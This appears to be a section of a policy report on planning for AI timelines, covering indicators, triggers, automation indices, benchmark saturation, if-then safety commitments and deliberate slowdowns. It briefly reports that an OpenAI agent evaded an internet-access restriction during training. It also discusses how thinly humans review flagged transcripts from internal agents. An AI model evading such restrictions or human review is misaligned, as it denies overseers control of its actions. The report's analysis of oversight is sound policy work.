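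Planners also have to allow for false alarms. Sarma and colleagues think that combining several imperfect signals matters more than finding one definitive measure. Suppose a government watches five independent indicators, each with a 10 percent chance of a false alarm in any quarter. If one alarm is enough to reopen the plan, the government will reopen it needlessly in 41 percent of quarters. If it requires two alarms in the same quarter, the figure falls to 8 percent. When a real change occurs and each indicator has a 70 percent chance of detecting it, at least two will detect it 97 percent of the time. Indicators that share a data source will do worse, because they will often be wrong together.

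### RAND's triggers and its warning

Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for revising longer timelines. The first is that AI systems have substantially automated more than half of AI research, and the second is that they show they can complete software engineering projects of several weeks on their own.

The same RAND report warns against treating indicators as tripwires that automatically trigger a strategic response. Sarma and colleagues argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people will dispute a threshold's significance when a system crosses it, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They think indicators are useful for structuring regular assessments and giving people a shared vocabulary.

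These positions are compatible if crossing a threshold triggers a review instead of a fixed response. The warning is persuasive for drastic measures, such as closing a laboratory, where misreading an indicator would do great damage, but weaker for minor, reversible ones. If a takeoff lasts months, a three-month review could use up most of the time available to respond, so planners could make a temporary restriction automatic and use the review to decide whether to renew it.

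RAND's software trigger also needs a success rate before anyone can apply it. Two working weeks are about 80 hours. If time horizons double every four months from Claude Opus 4.6's level, the 50 percent time horizon reaches 80 hours in January 2027 and the 80 percent time horizon in February 2028.

For much of 2026, nobody could have reliably measured 80 hours because of METR's 16-hour limit, so a government waiting for that reading would have kept waiting however capable the models became. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude Mythos Preview had already reached "at least" 16 hours. Even the longer tasks in METR's November update are easier to check than most real projects, so passing them would be incomplete evidence for RAND's trigger.

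### Why "leads" does not mean "automated"

The closest public measurement to RAND's research trigger is Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

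In August 2026 Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured areas was at AL5. Whether Anthropic had crossed RAND's threshold therefore depends on what "substantially automated" means:

| Meaning of "substantially automated" | Share in August 2026 | Above 50 percent? |
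|---|---|---|
| AI at least collaborates (AL3 or above) | More than 90 percent | Yes |
| AI leads (AL4 or above) | 26 percent | No |
| AI works alone (AL5) | None | No |

AL4 is a reasonable reading of RAND's phrase, but it falls short of automation in the ordinary sense because a person still chooses the task, supervises the work and decides what to do with the result.

A planner who adopts AL4 should expect the crossing soon. If the share kept rising by about four percentage points a month, it would reach 50 percent in February 2027. If it followed an S-shaped curve, as the spread of new technologies often does, it would reach 50 percent by about October 2026. The planner cannot tell from two measurements which path the share is following, and so needs another well before February.

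The index has other weaknesses. Anthropic built it from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to rate AI's work carries risks. Without a standard method, a figure of 40 percent from a second company would not show that it was further ahead.

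Anthropic published monitoring figures at the same time that bear on another assumption, that people can keep up with the work of AI agents. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts of their work each week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases went to people. People therefore reviewed about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts. If the number of flagged transcripts doubled and people still reviewed 50, the share would fall to one in 4,000. A planner who relies on human review could set a minimum for this share, and hire reviewers or limit the number of agents if the share falls below it.

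### Who takes the reading

Companies have the best data about their own research, but they also have an interest in what it shows. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its coarse, poorly framed questions.

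Staff surveys can overstate how much AI speeds up progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model put their productivity, on average, at about 12 times what it would be without AI. That is compatible with METR's twofold estimate if computing power or human decisions held back the rest of the work, but a planner who used the survey to measure progress would greatly overstate the acceleration.

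Anthropic's threshold is easier to interpret than the index. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes it as the point where AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic planned that by then it would have made its models harder to steal and would be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

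Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's filing with the US securities regulator, which says the decision was "based on what we expect from future models" and on the company's overall rate of progress. The safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, says the model had probably not met it. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the filing is about the company's direction and the safety document is about one model.

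Planners can avoid this confusion by specifying whether a threshold applies to a model or to a company, and whether a forecast can trigger it. Allowing forecasts gives more warning but leaves the company more room for judgement. If METR's suspicion about the July models is correct, almost four months passed before Anthropic declared the threshold met. A delay of four months instead of two would lower the 42-hour threshold in the worked example to about 30 hours.

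Outside evaluators can narrow this gap only if others can check their work. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the company's redactions made METR's findings harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster. That is a real danger, but a company could give the same reason for withholding almost any bad news. A government could reduce the problem by sending its own evaluators, who would see the evidence without publishing it.

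### Benchmarks that wear out

A benchmark can stop being a useful indicator when AI systems become too good at it. In 2020, when researchers introduced MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43 percent and human experts about 90. By 2023, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent. Sarma and colleagues explain that many leading models have since scored in the high 80s, so the test can hardly distinguish between them.

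FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, lost its usefulness as an indicator much faster. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5 percent. In early 2026 the RAND report still listed FrontierMath among the tests on which AI remained well below expert level. In September, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

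The first score is based on the 50 problems used at launch, and the second on the 43 left after a correction in June 2026. Removing seven problems could have raised the first score to at most about 7 percent. Epoch AI's update also addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, so early models may have lost points for correct answers. The rise was still very large, but planners cannot calculate a precise rate of progress from the two scores.

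Scores near the top of a test carry little information. Suppose the chance of solving a problem follows an S-shaped curve as ability grows. An improvement that raises one model's score from 50 to 73 percent would raise another's only from 95 to 98 percent. On a test of 43 problems, the same improvement would add ten correct answers in the middle of the scale and about one near the top. A planner should therefore set the threshold in the middle and choose a replacement test before scores reach the top. If the new test starts while the old one is still informative, the planner can compare the two.

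High scores can also mislead when models have seen the questions. In one study, GPT-4 correctly guessed a missing answer option in MMLU 57 percent of the time, which suggests that some of the test was in its training data. Similar doubts can arise when an AI company owns the test. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed learned this only when the company announced a model's results. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that change every month, private question sets and evaluators outside the AI companies.

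In November OpenAI proposed a different measure of the pace of progress. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that the company published how the *perplexity* of its models had changed over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It has no 100 percent mark for models to reach, and it can be measured before a model has learned to do anything useful. But companies would have to test their models on the same private text for their figures to be comparable. Perplexity would also miss improvements from later training, such as teaching a model to reason at length.

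### If-then commitments

An *if-then commitment* links a signpost to a safeguard. A developer promises that if a model reaches a certain capability, the developer will either have certain protections in place or stop work on the model. People who expect AGI in 2028 and people who expect it in 2050 can support the same commitment, because it mentions no date.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of 12 companies. Nine define capability thresholds, and eight set conditions for halting development. OpenAI's policy, for example, defines two capability levels. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger and needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of severe harm and needs safeguards even during development.

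The timing of a capability still matters because safeguards take time to build. If better security takes 18 months to install, a promise to have it ready when a capability appears depends on forecasting that capability at least 18 months ahead. A company without a forecast would have to start installing it now or accept that it might need to stop development later.

Whether a model meets the "if" in an if-then commitment also depends on how well evaluators draw out its abilities. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a test of software attacks in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of flaws of a common type. When researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71 percent on a single attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. A commitment with a threshold of 50 percent would have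 applied to the model only when it had the better tools and instructions.

Barnett and Thiergart think a single cause, such as a new training method, could produce a precursor and the dangerous ability at the same time. More frequent tests would not help in that case. Developers can reduce the danger by setting thresholds low and keeping each new model isolated until they have tested it, though a capable model might still cause harm during training.

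The action promised in an if-then commitment can also change. METR's count included the policy that Anthropic had in December 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

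There is a reasonable argument for this change, since a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But the new condition may rarely apply. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A government that had counted on Anthropic to stop at a dangerous threshold would have lost that protection without any change in AI's capabilities. So planners should treat a voluntary commitment as a separate assumption and use revisions to the company's policy as its signpost.

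### Deliberate slowdowns

The AI Futures Project's condition that AI progresses as fast as technically feasible was convenient when no leading company was slowing down, but OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in 2026.

In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks while preparing to deploy new models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that its largest planned run of this type stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported the same month that it had paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent evaded a restriction on internet access during training, and the company announced a pause in other training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Anthropic then postponed the start of training for its next major model by at least six weeks, from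 November to January, to improve its security and alignment.

These pauses probably had little effect on the industry's pace. Mowshowitz says OpenAI had released two newer models by late November, and Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial". Six weeks is about a third of the doubling time if time horizons double every four months, but almost all of it if they double every 45 days.

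Planners also have trouble confirming that a pause has happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. Its author accepts that something moved, because the company's prospectus also mentioned a delay, and a false statement there carries legal risk. But Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to continue.

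A pause in releases can also make public signposts misleading. Anthropic has stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and METR traced much of the recent acceleration to models the company had not released. A government that watched only public benchmarks could mistake a growing gap between public and private models for a slowdown. Its signposts should include unreleased models, as the signpost in the worked example does.

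A required waiting period could have a larger effect than a single pause. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on future models, with an exemption for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. If a company trains a new model every 45 days and each model has to finish its wait before the next cycle starts, a 14-day wait makes the cycle 31 percent longer and a 60-day wait makes it 2.3 times as long. If automated research cut the training cycle to 15 days, the 60-day wait would make it five times as long. A fixed wait therefore slows development proportionally more as training gets faster. The real effect would be smaller, because older models could continue the research during the wait.

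Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei's proposal would give officials the power to stop development, so it depends on those officials being trustworthy. Le Pogam also objects that large companies could shape the rules to exclude smaller rivals. Someone who accepts these objections might still include a legal slowdown in the scenario set, because a law can be likely to pass even if it is a bad idea.

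Planners can use three alternative assumptions about a slowdown: no slowdown, temporary pauses by individual companies, and a binding rule for all companies. A developer deciding when safeguards must be ready should still assume no slowdown. A research funder could use the other two to decide which studies an extra year would make possible. The signpost for a binding rule is a law with inspectors and penalties, since speeches and voluntary pauses are much easier to reverse.

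### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experts predicted a median date of 2030 for AI to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and superforecasters predicted 2035. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. In 2026 the institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

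*AI 2027* made the opposite error at first. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the progress it could measure in 2025 was very roughly 65 percent as fast as the scenario predicted. A planner who slowed the rest of the scenario to match would have moved an event 24 months away to 37 months away. By November there was reason to move it closer again. Mowshowitz wrote that METR's finding of a twofold speed-up put Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario, and that METR's report had led many people to shorten their timelines.

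The AI Futures Project graded a collection of predictions about the whole field, while METR estimated the pace of improvement at one company on well-defined tasks. The scenario could therefore have overestimated progress across the field and still underestimated that company's progress on those tasks. Planners should grade each assumption separately and correct only the ones that failed.

This record provides little evidence about who will be right about AGI. Sarma and colleagues note that people who predict test scores well over one or two years may still do badly on a vague question about the distant future. The record justifies extending ranges for benchmark scores towards faster progress, but it gives much less reason to bring forward forecasts of job losses.

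Planners can learn more from their own record if they write down in advance the reading they expect for each signpost. Suppose a team expected Anthropic's research to be 1.2 times as fast as before, with a range of 1 to 1.5. METR's central estimate would fall outside that range, so the team would have to reconsider the assumption behind its forecast. A team that had expected anything from 1 to 3 could keep its range, but should ask whether one plan works across that whole range.
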